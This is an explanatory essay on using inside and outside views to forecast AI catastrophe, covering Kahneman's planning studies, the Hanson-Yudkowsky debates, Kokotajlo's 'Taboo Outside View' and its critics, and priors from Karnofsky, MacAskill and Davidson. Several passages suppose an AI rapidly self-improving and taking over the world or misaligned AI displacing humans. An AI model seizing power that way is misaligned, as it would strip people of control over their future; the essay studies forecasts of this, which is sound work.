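# Inside view and outside view in forecasting AI catastrophe, and Kokotajlo's "Taboo 'Outside View'"

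## From late school projects to the singularity: the distinction and its first use on AI, 1993 to 2010

A forecaster who takes the inside view studies the details of the case at hand, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely sequence of events. One who takes the outside view instead finds a set of similar past cases (the reference class) and asks how often the outcome occurred among them (the base rate). Psychologists developed the distinction by studying late projects and overconfident planners. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, meaning roughly human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems, have since argued over how to apply it. No such catastrophe has happened, so forecasters who agree about the technology can still disagree about which reference class it belongs to. By 2021 the two terms covered so many different methods that the researcher Daniel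 Kokotajlo proposed dropping them.

### Late projects

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the terms "inside view" and "outside view", but later writers on AI argued over Kahneman and Lovallo's *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), a paper on how people in organisations take risks. The two argued that decision makers treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and anchor their forecasts on plans and scenarios, which makes the forecasts too optimistic.

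Their example was one of Kahneman's own failures, which the blog post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints. In 1976 he was working with a team on a curriculum to teach judgement and decision making in Israeli high schools. After about a year he asked everyone to write down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked the team's expert on curriculum development to recall other teams at the same stage that had also started from nothing. The expert said that about 40% of them had later given up. Of the rest, he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He could think of nothing that made this team better than the others, and said it was, if anything, slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

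The reference class here is teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and the 40% is a base rate. The expert had known both all along. Kahneman later recalled in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the expert's own written estimate was still within the group's optimistic range, because until someone asked the question he had never connected what he knew of other teams with his forecast for this one.

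Kahneman called the close match between forecast and result in the story "surely a fluke" and admitted that one man's recollections fall short of scientific evidence. The rule he drew from it was to start with a baseline prediction, based only on the category, and then adjust for what you know about the case. If you know only that a woman lives in New York City, your best guess at her height is the average for women there. If you then learn that her son is the starting centre of his school basketball team, you should guess higher. This rule is milder than ignoring the details altogether, and the difference becomes important once people start telling each other to stop adjusting.

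*Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994) found that people underestimate how long their own tasks will take, but not how long other people's will. Participants in the AI debate repeatedly cited figures that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, collected in *Planning Fallacy* (2007). Students named dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. Only 13% finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date, and 45% by their 99% date.

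Planning in more detail made people's predictions less accurate. In one experiment, a group asked to plan where, when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected on average to finish more than a week before Christmas. A group asked only for a date expected to finish four days before. Both finished about three days before. Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before. When asked about similar tasks in the past, they said they had finished those one day before the deadline too.

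One commenter on the post added, based on their reading of the literature, that students who predicted earlier finishes did tend to finish earlier, a qualification that is rarely repeated. The students' inside-view predictions were much too early, but they put the students in roughly the right order.

### The 2005 exchange

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applied the distinction to technology in October 2005, on a mailing list for enthusiasts of radical future technology. His opening message in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) quoted a review by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who warned that people absorbed in a scenario can grow more confident in far-fetched outcomes, even when their base rates are low. Hanson asked whether people overestimate technical change because they picture the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking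 up how long similar innovations took.

Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, answered that "There *is* no outside view of when AI will arrive". He argued that the method needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning repeated draws from one unchanging process. A curriculum project has such data and an obvious reference class, but AI has only analogies, which people tend to pick after deciding what the answer should be. He was equally sceptical of his own side, and said that anyone who put a date on AI's arrival, by whatever method, was fooling himself.

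Hanson still proposed a reference class, consisting of every occasion on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing like it had ever happened. The forecaster would then count how many of the events came about and how long they took. Yudkowsky thought this proposal revealed the weakness of Hanson's approach. He asked why Hanson had chosen that class and not predictions about technology, or predictions by people whose names end in N. No one keeps a list of such predictions, so whoever compiles one must decide what counts, and will remember the famous successes or the famous failures more easily depending on the thesis they started with. For Yudkowsky, a proper outside view requires being able to open a statistical paper, or ask an expert, and learn what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

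Hanson replied that Kahneman and Lovallo had set no such restriction. They had warned of the opposite error, treating an important decision as unique even when useful statistics are available. He wrote that the inside view is so often bad that "even a crude outside view is ...", much as simple linear models often beat the intuition of people with far more elaborate theories.

Hanson was right about the paper, but the improvement he was counting on came from homework, shopping and other problems with many past cases and outcomes that were soon known. The experiments also corrected an error whose direction was already known, which is that people finish later than they plan to. Nobody had shown which way people err when they forecast a machine that doesn't exist yet, let alone its effects on them.

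### Hanson's four growth modes

Hanson gave his own outside view in June 2008, in the blog post *Outside View of Singularity* and, at greater length, in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*. He used "singularity" to mean an overwhelming departure from earlier trends, followed by very fast change.

He begins by observing that growth over the very long run is mostly steady. Whatever is growing doubles at a regular interval for a whole era, despite any number of inventions, and only rarely switches abruptly to a much shorter interval. Farming and industry each brought such a switch, but writing, fire and computers did not. The dates and doubling times below are Hanson's, as listed in Yudkowsky's *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), and the last column is calculated by simple division.

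| Growth mode | Began | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains (size) | 550 million BC | 34 million years | |
| Human hunters (population) | 2 million BC | 230,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farmers | 4700 BC | 860 years | about 270-fold |
| Industry (economic output) | about 1730 | 58 years at first, now about 15 | about 60-fold |

By Hanson's count, the hunting economy doubled nine times before farming overtook it, and the farming economy doubled seven times before industry overtook it. The industrial economy had already doubled ten times by 2008, so on that pattern a new growth mode is overdue. If the brain era, with its sixteen doublings, is the better guide, the switch should come by about 2075.

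Hanson's last step was to apply the old speed-ups to the present economy. He took a range of 60- to 250-fold and concluded that world output, now doubling about every 15 years, would double every week to month. Yudkowsky's post gives the prediction as one to two weeks. Neither range quite follows from the inputs, because 15 years divided by 60 is three months, and divided by 250 is about three weeks. A doubling time of one to two weeks would require a speed-up of roughly 400- to 800-fold, larger than any in the table. The slip hardly affects the argument, since an economy that doubled every three months would also be unprecedented, but it shows that three past ratios give only a loose estimate of a fourth. Hanson added that if the change came on as gradually as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling annually within three years of the first clear sign, and might grow a million-fold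 in the two years after that.

From the same history, Hanson expected the next transition to bring moderate inequality and "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". Some people feared that such an AI might improve itself within weeks until it could take over. Hanson thought the advantage of going first had shrunk with each transition because fewer generations now pass in one doubling time, knowledge leaks to rivals more easily, and economies depend on one another, so Britain gained little on the rest of Western Europe by industrialising first. A commenter objected that farmers and factory owners could not hide their methods, whereas the owner of an AI can keep the code on a private server. This is an inside-view objection, and a fair one, because Hanson's explanation of the trend relies on leaks.

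Later in 2008 the two men argued the matter in blog posts, which *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects. There Hanson tried a closer comparison. In the 1960s Douglas Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and his gifted team pioneered the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. This was about as good a case of tools improving tools as one could find, but it displaced almost nobody, and Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson had opened the debate by imagining a company that planned to keep improving its own tools until it could take over the world, and had asked what would make such a plan believable. Yudkowsky answered that the company would need an advance on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, then added that this was the wrong list because farming "sets too low a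 standard".

His general objection, in *The Weak Inside View* (November 2008), is that it is risky to extend a trend past a point where its causes change. His example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which human engineers produced while thinking at the speed of human neurons. If minds a million times faster replaced them, progress ought to speed up, though he would not say by how much or along what curve. He calls this a weak inside view because the causal argument yields a direction but no figures. One commenter replied that each generation of chips already takes more machine help to design than the last, just to keep the doubling time constant, and that people who bet against the curve had mostly lost.

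Yudkowsky closed by asking Hanson how surprised he would be if the sequence of growth modes did not continue. A commenter, evidently Hanson, put the chance of that between a quarter and a half. So Hanson held the best-known outside view of the singularity with about 50% to 75% confidence, considerably less than the tone of the post suggests.

### Reference class tennis

Early in 2010 a blogger called taw used the method on LessWrong, a group blog about reasoning, and reached a very different conclusion. The blogger grouped belief in a singularity with other beliefs that a new world, good or evil, was coming. By taw's count such beliefs had come true 0% of the time, so taw dismissed the singularity too.

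Yudkowsky replied in February with *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. He called this sort of dispute reference class tennis, in which each side picks a class that favours its own conclusion. To show how easily he could do the same, he suggested that AI that improves its own design might belong with the great changes in how complex things come to exist. He named two such changes, the origin of life and the arrival of human design alongside evolution. Judging by that class, anyone who predicts more of the same will end up looking absurdly cautious.

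The three reference classes lead to different forecasts. If AI belongs with taw's failed prophecies, nothing happens. If it belongs with Hanson's growth modes, the whole world economy accelerates and no single project pulls far ahead. The origin of life and of human design suggest a break too large for older trends to describe, and Yudkowsky expected a local one, in which a single AI pulls far ahead of everyone else. The failed prophecies put the risk of catastrophe near zero, and the growth modes make a takeover by one machine unlikely. The third class contains only two events, which is too few to support a percentage, and its main effect is to remove the reassurance the other two offer. Yudkowsky pointed out that the outcome would not settle which class had been the right one to use, because whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that it resembled agriculture and not the origin of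 life, or the other way round.

Yudkowsky then asked why the method works on homework. Suppose a student has missed three planned finishing dates by more than a week each time, and you have records of many other students doing the same. When the student says this essay will be different, you can reasonably ignore that and predict that it will be finished one day before the deadline. The new essay is like another ball drawn from a barrel that has already yielded many. He based his test for an outside view on this example. The new case must differ from the past cases no more than they differ from each other, and similar forces must be at work in all of them.

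The comparative half of the test can exclude little when the members of a class differ greatly from each other. Hanson's class includes animal brains and the steam age, which are so unlike each other that AI may well be no further from either. The test therefore depends mostly on the requirement of similar forces, and judging whether the forces are similar requires some account of how each case operates, which is an inside view.

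Yudkowsky objected more sharply to the advice that people stop arguing once they had an outside-view estimate. In his 2008 post, Hanson had told readers to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception, and had attributed the preference for inside views to a wish to show off inside knowledge. Yudkowsky said that even if the growth series is interesting evidence, it is a separate claim that further argument would only make the estimate worse. That claim rests on evidence about students and their essays, and nobody has tested it on self-improving machines.

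The comments open with Hanson's replies. He thought it unfair to portray him as trying to end the discussion, since he had spent more time than most on Yudkowsky's arguments and had offered far more than one projection. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end discussions, but said he had done so in this post. Another commenter defended Hanson, arguing that he could predict that a certain kind of evidence would turn out weak without forbidding anyone from presenting it.

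Hanson also stopped treating the inside and outside views as opposed methods. He wrote that they lie on a continuum, depending on the kind of abstraction the forecaster uses and how well grounded it is. Outside views rely on surface features of widely known value, while inside views rely on more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He and Yudkowsky disagreed over two such concepts, "intelligence" and "self-improving". Hanson wanted to know what detail they left out and how other people had fared when reasoning with them. Yudkowsky doubted that using concepts nearer the surface was enough to win an argument. He preferred to list the underlying events without their labels and ask how much they reveal about the case in question. He thought the inference from the invention of agriculture to self-improving AI looked pretty weak when examined that way.

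## Kokotajlo's proposal to drop the terms, and the replies to it, 2021 to 2026

Kokotajlo (2021) argued against both terms in *Taboo “Outside View”*. He posted the essay on LessWrong on 17 June, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with the worst outcomes of advanced AI, also published it. In LessWrong's jargon, "tabooing" a word means banning it from a discussion so that everyone has to spell out what they mean.

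Kokotajlo, who later became known for detailed scenarios of AI development, included himself in this criticism. Two years earlier he had summarised the research behind *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book about unusually accurate forecasters, and had urged people to use the outside view far more. He now thought the term was doing more harm than good. He opened with someone's remark to him that nobody has ever seen an AGI takeoff (a rapid rise of artificial general intelligence to great power), so understanding one requires outside-view considerations. Kokotajlo thought this was exactly backwards, because the outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs to learn from.

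A commenter defended the remark, saying that with no past takeoffs to learn from, we lack good reference classes, but we lack a good model of the process even more. Kokotajlo replied that models often work in completely new situations, and that engineers first landed people on the Moon by modelling the flight, with no earlier landings to count.

### The two lists

Kokotajlo listed what people called outside views and what they called inside views, based on what he described as a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations. The table gives both lists, slightly reordered to put related methods side by side.

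| What people called an outside view | What people called an inside view |
|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | A "gears-level" model, which specifies the parts and how they act on each other |
| Extrapolating a trend | Extrapolating a trend, with an argument for choosing that one |
| Deference to many people, such as a survey of experts or a market | Deference to a few trusted people |
| Priors, including ones that come from raw intuition | Intuition after imagining the case in detail |
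| Correcting for a bias | Having any model at all |
| The anti-weirdness heuristic: doubting a claim because it sounds strange | Expertise in the subject |
| "Foxy aggregation": averaging several methods, with weights chosen by intuition | |
| Ajeya Cotra's timelines model | Ajeya Cotra's timelines model |

Cotra's model, which appears in both columns, estimates how much computing power it would take to train an AI that could transform the world, and when someone could afford that much. Kokotajlo explained that the model looks like an inside view compared with simply extrapolating economic growth, and like an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Other methods can be placed in either column almost as easily. Extrapolating a trend becomes an inside view once somebody gives a reason for choosing that trend, and deference becomes one when the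 group being deferred to is small enough.

Kokotajlo wrote that, as far as he could tell from Kahneman and Lovallo's paper, "outside view" had originally meant reference class forecasting and little else. He granted that the newer uses might share some pattern, since an intuition can be a sort of unconscious matching to past cases. But he thought he could rearrange the items on the two lists into several other divisions that were at least as principled.

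He had the impression that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" still involved a reference class, though he hadn't counted. Some readers reported a different experience. One knew of hardly any use beyond reference classes and trends. Another pointed out that LessWrong's page on the term gave the original definition and linked to an article on reference class forecasting. But several others had also noticed people drifting from the original meaning, and Kokotajlo had done so himself after reviewing the literature, which suggests that knowing the definition does little to prevent it.

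### What the mixture does to a forecast

When someone says that X is unlikely "on the outside view", the listener can't tell how the speaker reached that conclusion. Kokotajlo used to ask, and found that the speaker sometimes had a reference class with a dataset, as Tom Davidson did in his work on when transformative AI might arrive, and sometimes only meant that the claim sounded strange.

He also objected to a recipe he had caught himself following. The forecaster makes one estimate with outside-view methods and another with inside-view methods (but only if they feel like an expert), then takes a weighted sum, choosing the weights by intuition. In a made-up example, the outside-view estimate of an AI catastrophe is 1% and the inside-view estimate is 50%. With equal weights the answer is 25.5%, and with nine-tenths of the weight on the outside view it is 5.9%. The answer depends heavily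 on the weights, and the forecaster has no evidence for them.

People credited this recipe to Tetlock. In a comment, Kokotajlo reproduced his own earlier summary of what Tetlock advises, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Break the question into smaller questions if you can answer those more rigorously.
2. Take the outside view on the smaller questions, and on the main one if possible, then adjust cautiously for other considerations.
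3. Look for other perspectives, both on the smaller questions and on how to divide the main one. You can also generate some yourself.
4. Repeat until further work stops helping much.
5. Base the final forecast on a combination of models, reference classes, expert opinions and so on.

One reader thought Tetlock's advice closely resembled the recipe Kokotajlo was attacking, since both start with an outside view and then add an inside view. Kokotajlo answered that Tetlock tells everyone to adjust for the details, whereas the recipe reserves that step for people who feel qualified, even though Tetlock has plenty of evidence that experts do badly with inside views. Tetlock's first step also requires the forecaster to think about the parts of a case before looking up any base rate. A forecaster with no reference class for an AI catastrophe as a whole might still find a decent one for some part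 of it. For example, they could look at how often companies delay a product when their own safety staff object.

The reader's comparison is fair as long as "outside view" means a reference class. It fails under the wider meaning, because the "outside" half could then be a survey, a hunch about priors or a dislike of science fiction. Kokotajlo later admitted he shouldn't have called the recipe bogus. He thought it probably beat pure intuition, because people who use it look at the problem in more than one way before settling on a number. But he knew of essentially no evidence that sorting methods into "outside" and "inside" works better than sorting them at random.

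Kokotajlo's most serious complaint was that people trusted other methods called "outside view" because reference classes had done well in experiments on planning. He gave bias correction as an example. The original finding was that forecasters can correct a bias by consulting a reference class. But Kokotajlo kept hearing people say that we are biased towards some conclusion, so "in accordance with the outside view" they would move their estimate the other way. They chose the size of the move by intuition and didn't look for biases in the opposite direction. That may be reasonable, but the studies of late essays and curriculum projects don't support it.

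### One sentence in four versions

Kokotajlo considered asking people to return to the original meaning but instead offered a list of more specific words. Several could replace "outside view" in the sentence "On the outside view, AI doom is unlikely", and each produces a claim that needs different evidence.

The sentence might become this reference class claim: "People have predicted that many new technologies would destroy humanity, and none has, so AI probably won't." To support it, the speaker needs a reasonably long list of such predictions, selected by a rule fixed before looking at the outcomes. The technologies on the list must be as similar to AI as they are to each other. A critic can attack the claim by finding omitted cases or by showing that most of the listed technologies could not have killed everyone even if things had gone badly.

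Kokotajlo describes an analogy as a reference class with lower standards, in which the sample can be small and the similarities weaker. The analogy "AI is like nuclear power, which was dangerous but which people learned to manage" rests on a single case, so counting cases doesn't help. The speaker has to show that AI resembles nuclear power in whatever made nuclear power manageable. If nuclear power was manageable because reactors don't make plans and accidents stay local, the speaker needs a reason to expect the same of advanced AI.

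If the speaker was deferring, the sentence should be something like "Most of the experts in this survey think doom is unlikely, and I'm adopting their estimate." The listener would then want to know who the experts are, how accurate they have been on comparable questions, and whether they reached their opinions separately. Fifty experts who have all moved towards what they take to be the consensus may provide little more information than five who haven't. This is a good reason to keep another of Kokotajlo's terms, "independent impression", which means what you would believe if you weren't deferring to anyone.

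In the anti-weirdness version, the speaker argues that a claim sounds like the plot of a film and that most such claims are false. To support this, the speaker would need to know how often similarly strange claims from similar sources have come true, because claims from people building AI may have a very different record from claims by a stranger in the street. The speaker should also ask whether the claim sounds strange only because few people have thought about it.

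Evidence against one of these claims need not weaken the others. For example, a new survey showing that experts had become more worried would undermine the deference version without changing the history of failed predictions. The original sentence doesn't separate the claims, so a speaker who loses the argument about the survey can switch to the failed predictions without appearing to change position. Kokotajlo's vocabulary identifies the method but not the probability. In all four rewrites, "unlikely" could mean one in a thousand or one in five, and the listener would have to ask for the number.

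Readers sometimes thought Kokotajlo was arguing against outside views. He wrote that he loved reference classes and trend extrapolation, and that every tool on both lists was appropriate in some situation, even "the anti-weirdness heuristic." He told one critic that he would have written a very different post if he had meant that people overrated the first list and underrated the second.

### Yudkowsky and Garfinkel

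Yudkowsky agreed with Kokotajlo about the problem but doubted that dropping the terms would fix it. In a comment, he predicted that people would just start calling whatever they did "reference class forecasting", and could still play reference class tennis and claim to be doing what Tetlock's forecasters do. He repeated his similarity test from 2010 and said that anything that fails it is an analogy. A good forecaster might extend a trend that has run straight for 20 years by another five, then adjust with some humility about how trends can break. Yudkowsky saw little resemblance between that and picking five historical events with the same outcome and announcing that a sixth will go the same way.

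Kokotajlo added "analogy" to his vocabulary in response. He still expected the change of words to help, because "the outside view" sounds as if there were only one, while "reference class" prompts a listener to ask which class the speaker chose and why it is the best one.

Another commenter thought Yudkowsky had drawn the line too sharply. Even someone predicting when they will finish their Christmas shopping has to decide whether to count the last ten years, all the years since they grew up, or their whole life. That choice is far easier than choosing a reference class for AI, but it still takes judgement. If the commenter is right, Yudkowsky's test puts forecasts on a scale from tight reference classes to loose analogies, and anyone applying it has to judge where an argument about AI falls.

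The longest disagreement was with Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, who hadn't found the terms confusing in practice. When people he knew mentioned an outside view, they usually said which trend or group of experts they meant, and if they didn't, he was happy to ask. He thought the real problem was the word "the", and that people should say "an outside view" instead. He credited this suggestion to Michael Aird, who had made it in a comment on a post where Garfinkel had relied too heavily on one reference class.

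Garfinkel also thought that everything on the first list except foxy aggregation belonged together. He defined an outside view as statistical or reference-class reasoning, or, put negatively, as reasoning that makes little use of deduction or of causal models of the subject. Deference fits because it relies on experts usually being right about their own field. Trend extrapolation fits because long trends don't usually stop abruptly. The anti-weirdness heuristic fits too. If a stranger hands you a flyer claiming that the government has a cancer treatment based on entangled particles and that political elites are hoarding it, you can dismiss the claim without knowing any physics, because nearly all claims like that on flyers are false.

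Garfinkel had a practical reason for keeping the term. He believed that people are often very bad at causal reasoning about complicated social events, but prefer it because it is more satisfying and lets them show what they know. Someone who gives up a poor outside view may replace it with a worse inside view. He added that the forecasters in Tetlock's tournaments also had many reference classes to choose from and managed well enough, which is some evidence that choosing one is not hopeless. He accepted that this evidence weakens as questions become less like those in the tournaments.

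Kokotajlo agreed with much of this as long as "outside view" meant a reference class in the strict sense. He asked what evidence there was that people underrate the other methods on the list. He also said that Garfinkel's two definitions were not obviously the same, and that he kept having to ask himself which one was meant. He said he could agree with a sentence in which Garfinkel wrote "causal/deductive reasoning", but wouldn't have agreed if it had said "inside view".

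Garfinkel's definition shows that the methods share a form, but they don't share a track record. He conceded that the people in Tetlock's tournaments probably almost never dismissed a possible coup in Venezuela because it sounded weird, so the tournament results are little evidence of how well dismissing weird-sounding predictions works. Kokotajlo's complaint that some methods get undeserved credit from Tetlock's results therefore holds up better than his complaint that the term confuses listeners, which depends on whom you talk to.

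Garfinkel then described a case in which he thought people had given an outside view too little weight. A few years earlier, he had often heard that AI systems had become roughly as intelligent as insects at about the time that computers matched the computing power of an insect's brain. If so, human-level intelligence might arrive along with human-level computing power, perhaps quite soon. Garfinkel pointed out that clever people had formed this impression before. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that AI had reached approximately insect level in the 1970s. In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec compared the best machines of his day to insects. In the 1990s another roboticist, Rodney Brooks, built a research programme on going from insect-level to human-level intelligence. Anyone who knew this history should have been slower to trust the new comparison.

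Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that these cases belonged together. He read Bostrom's remark as a throwaway line in which "insect-level" meant "pretty dumb", and noted that Bostrom had presented no evidence of what those systems could do. Bostrom's larger point, that early AI failed because computers were too small, had held up well. Moravec had sometimes used the phrase for particular behaviours, such as following a pheromone trail or flying towards a light. Christiano said he would be more cautious if any of these people had carefully compared a machine's behaviour with an insect's and found them equal.

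Garfinkel accepted that Bostrom might have been joking, but thought Brooks had meant the comparison very seriously, even if Brooks had claimed only that his robots came close. He concluded that the history gave good reason to distrust vague impressions, and weaker reason to distrust the careful comparisons people had begun to make. One participant who thought simulated robots were about level with insects then admitted that this belief came mostly from watching videos and reading a few chapters on insect learning, and that it was fair to class it with Brooks's.

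Garfinkel's reference class began with three members, and the argument about it depended on what Bostrom meant by one sentence and how closely Brooks had looked at his robots. The participants could decide who belonged only by examining each case in detail. The exercise was still useful because it led one of them to notice how little evidence there was for a belief.

### Whether the taboo helped

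LessWrong asks its members to review old posts, and it published the voting results for 2021 posts in February 2023. Alex Altair's review of *Taboo "Outside View"* praises the writing but rejects the main recommendation. Altair had found the distinction between inside and outside views extremely useful, and said that remembering to take an outside view had often made his beliefs more accurate. He thought many of the uses on Kokotajlo's lists were perfectly valid. He argued that people also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but nobody concludes that we should give up those words.

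Altair also thought Kokotajlo had misunderstood what a taboo is for. You temporarily set a word aside to remember why you wanted the concept and see whether breaking it down helps, and then you may use the word again. Kokotajlo had recommended a permanent ban. As Altair remembered it, people who repeated the slogan tended to make conversations worse. He would have preferred milder advice, that people pause before using the term, consider whether they mean something more specific, and ask others what they mean by it.

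Kokotajlo called this version very sensible but stood by his own. He asked Altair for examples of conversations that had suffered, and suggested a poll would be the ideal way to find out whether people had taken the ban too far. Another reviewer, writing under *Taboo “Outside View”*, reported the opposite experience, having heard somebody cite the essay in person and found that it "immediately improved the discussion".

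A third reviewer fell between them. The essay confirmed this reviewer's sense that calling Hanson's series of growth modes an "outside view" made the reasoning sound stronger than it was. But the reviewer kept using both terms, "outside" for arguments from patterns and "inside" for arguments from mechanisms, without implying that either had scientific backing. This seems a workable compromise, as long as listeners know the speaker is using the terms this way.

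Kokotajlo had already found it hard to get people to drop the terms. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, had described part of his case for a research proposal as his "inside view", and in August 2021 Kokotajlo suggested that he write "real reason" instead. Hubinger replied that he had understood "inside view" to mean any method other than reference class forecasting, and that in this case it also happened to be his real reason. Kokotajlo said he regretted bringing it up, and that it was fair enough if people still felt they needed the terms after reading his essay.

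The essay still came up in 2026, in an argument about catastrophe itself. A LessWrong member had reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The reviewer set out the arguments of the book and its critics, and in the conclusion described the outside view as thinking of advanced AI as another powerful technology, like the internet, nuclear energy or biotechnology. On 24 January 2026 a commenter linked to *Taboo "Outside View"* and objected that the reviewer had picked a reference class, or "not even that, a particular analogy", and labelled it the outside view.

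The reviewer told the critic that the conclusion was probably the weakest part of the piece. The reviewer had sought a middle ground between the book and its critics by treating AI as a risky technology that would not end the world, and still wasn't sure what the conclusion should be. The reviewer now preferred to spread probability over different levels of difficulty in making AI safe, and to look for experiments that would show which level was correct.

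## What reference classes imply: Karnofsky on the burden of proof, and priors for extinction, 2021 to 2024

Naming a reference class, as Kokotajlo advises, still leaves the forecaster to work out what probability it implies. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, examined a reaction he had once had himself, that transformative AI this century is too wild an idea to accept without extremely good arguments, by working out such probabilities. He defined transformative AI as AI "powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future". In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he estimated the chance of it arriving at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

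He then added two steps. If transformative AI arrives, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that humans would soon stop being the main force in world events, replaced by digital people, misaligned AI or something else. If that happens, he thought there was at least a 50% chance that the new main force would be able to create a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation lasting billions of years. Halving the two-thirds chance of transformative AI once gives 33%, and halving it twice gives 17%. These figures roughly match the 15 to 30% chance he gave to this being the "most important century", which covers both catastrophes and other outcomes.

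### The century as a reference class

Karnofsky suggested that when a claim seems too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, if a founder says their startup will be the next Google, you can point out that almost none of the huge number of startups end up like Google. That gives you a low prior, and the founder has to show what makes this startup different.

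For the claim that this is the most important century, the obvious reference class is all centuries. Depending on who counts as human, humans have existed for between 50,000 and 5 million years, or 500 to 50,000 centuries. If the future is as long as the past, there will be 1,000 to 100,000 centuries in total, and the prior for any one of them is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, as Karnofsky thinks it might, the prior falls below 1 in 10 million.

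The philosopher William MacAskill had made a related argument about people in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill 2020). He considered the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, defining influence as how much good someone can expect to do by spending a given amount of resources. He started from the rule that you should reason as if you were a random draw from everyone who ever lives. For example, if you live in Scotland, your prior chance of being one of the 100 funniest people there is 100 in 5.4 million. Similarly, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, your prior chance of being among the million most influential people ever is one in a hundred million.

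Getting from there to 10% requires evidence about ten million times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. MacAskill estimated that the evidence from a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a factor of about three. He also called the claim "fishy". If you deal a pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, you should suspect that nobody shuffled it. Someone who concludes that they live at the hinge of history should likewise suspect their own reasoning, since people tend to overrate what is happening around them.

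Karnofsky replied that if humanity has billions of years ahead, we are among the very earliest people, and it is much more plausible that such early people would be unusually important. He thought it reasonable to expect a galaxy-wide civilisation to begin within the next 1,000 centuries, or to give a 10% chance that it begins within the next 100 centuries. Either way, each century has about a 1/1,000 chance of being the decisive one, which he said was still about 100 times too low to match his own estimates. To raise a 1/1,000 prior to 15%, the evidence must be about 180 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. To raise it to 30%, the evidence must be about 430 times as likely.

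MacAskill conceded a point that leads to nearly the same result. If the world economy grew by 2% a year for 10,000 years, it would produce 10^19 times today's output for every atom in the galaxy, so growth at the present rate can last only a brief period. He accepted that anyone who sees at least a 10% chance that the most influential time falls in such a period should also see at least a 10% chance that it falls in our own 10,000 years. Spread evenly over those 100 centuries, 10% gives each century a probability of 1/1,000.

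The two therefore disagree mainly about whether informal arguments about AI can justify an update by a factor of several hundred. MacAskill doubted it, because nobody has a good record of judging the long-run importance of events. Very large updates are ordinary when the evidence is direct, though. In MacAskill's example, looking at a dealt pack of cards is enough to overcome a prior of 1 in 10^68 for that particular order. Arguments about a machine nobody has built are much weaker evidence than looking at the cards, but watching people build the machine would not be much weaker.

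### Counting failed years

Centuries are a crude reference class for a question about technology. Tom Davidson, whom Kokotajlo had mentioned as someone with a real dataset behind his outside view, used research projects instead. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort has gone into the field and that nobody has yet built AGI. AGI here means software that does virtually any cognitive task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

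Laplace's rule initially treats every possible success rate as equally likely, then updates on each failure. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16. But it implies that in 1956 the probability of AGI was 50% within a year and 91% within ten. Davidson thought this far too optimistic, since ambitious projects almost never succeed in their first year. He replaced the 50% with a much lower "first-trial probability", f.

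In the version he mostly used, the chance of success in the next year, after n failures, is 1/(1/f + n). To get the chance of success at some point in the next m years, multiply together the chances of failing in each of them and subtract the result from one. Most of the terms cancel, leaving:

m / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

With f at 1/300, 65 failed years and 15 to come, the probability is 15/379, or 4.0%. Davidson got 4.2% (16/379) in his report because he counted 64 failed years and 16 to come.

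He chose f by asking what four reference classes would suggest.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative Davidson found it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; about 1/300 if cautious, 1/50 if optimistic | Most |
| Technology that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat |
| High-impact technology that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on stricter assumptions | Weakly |
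| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least |

The conjectures had the best data, but Davidson doubted that solving one is much like building AGI. He called all four arguments fairly weak and settled on 1/300, which means a 25% chance of success in the first hundred years of trying. Raising the value from 1/1,000 to 1/100 raises the probability of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%.

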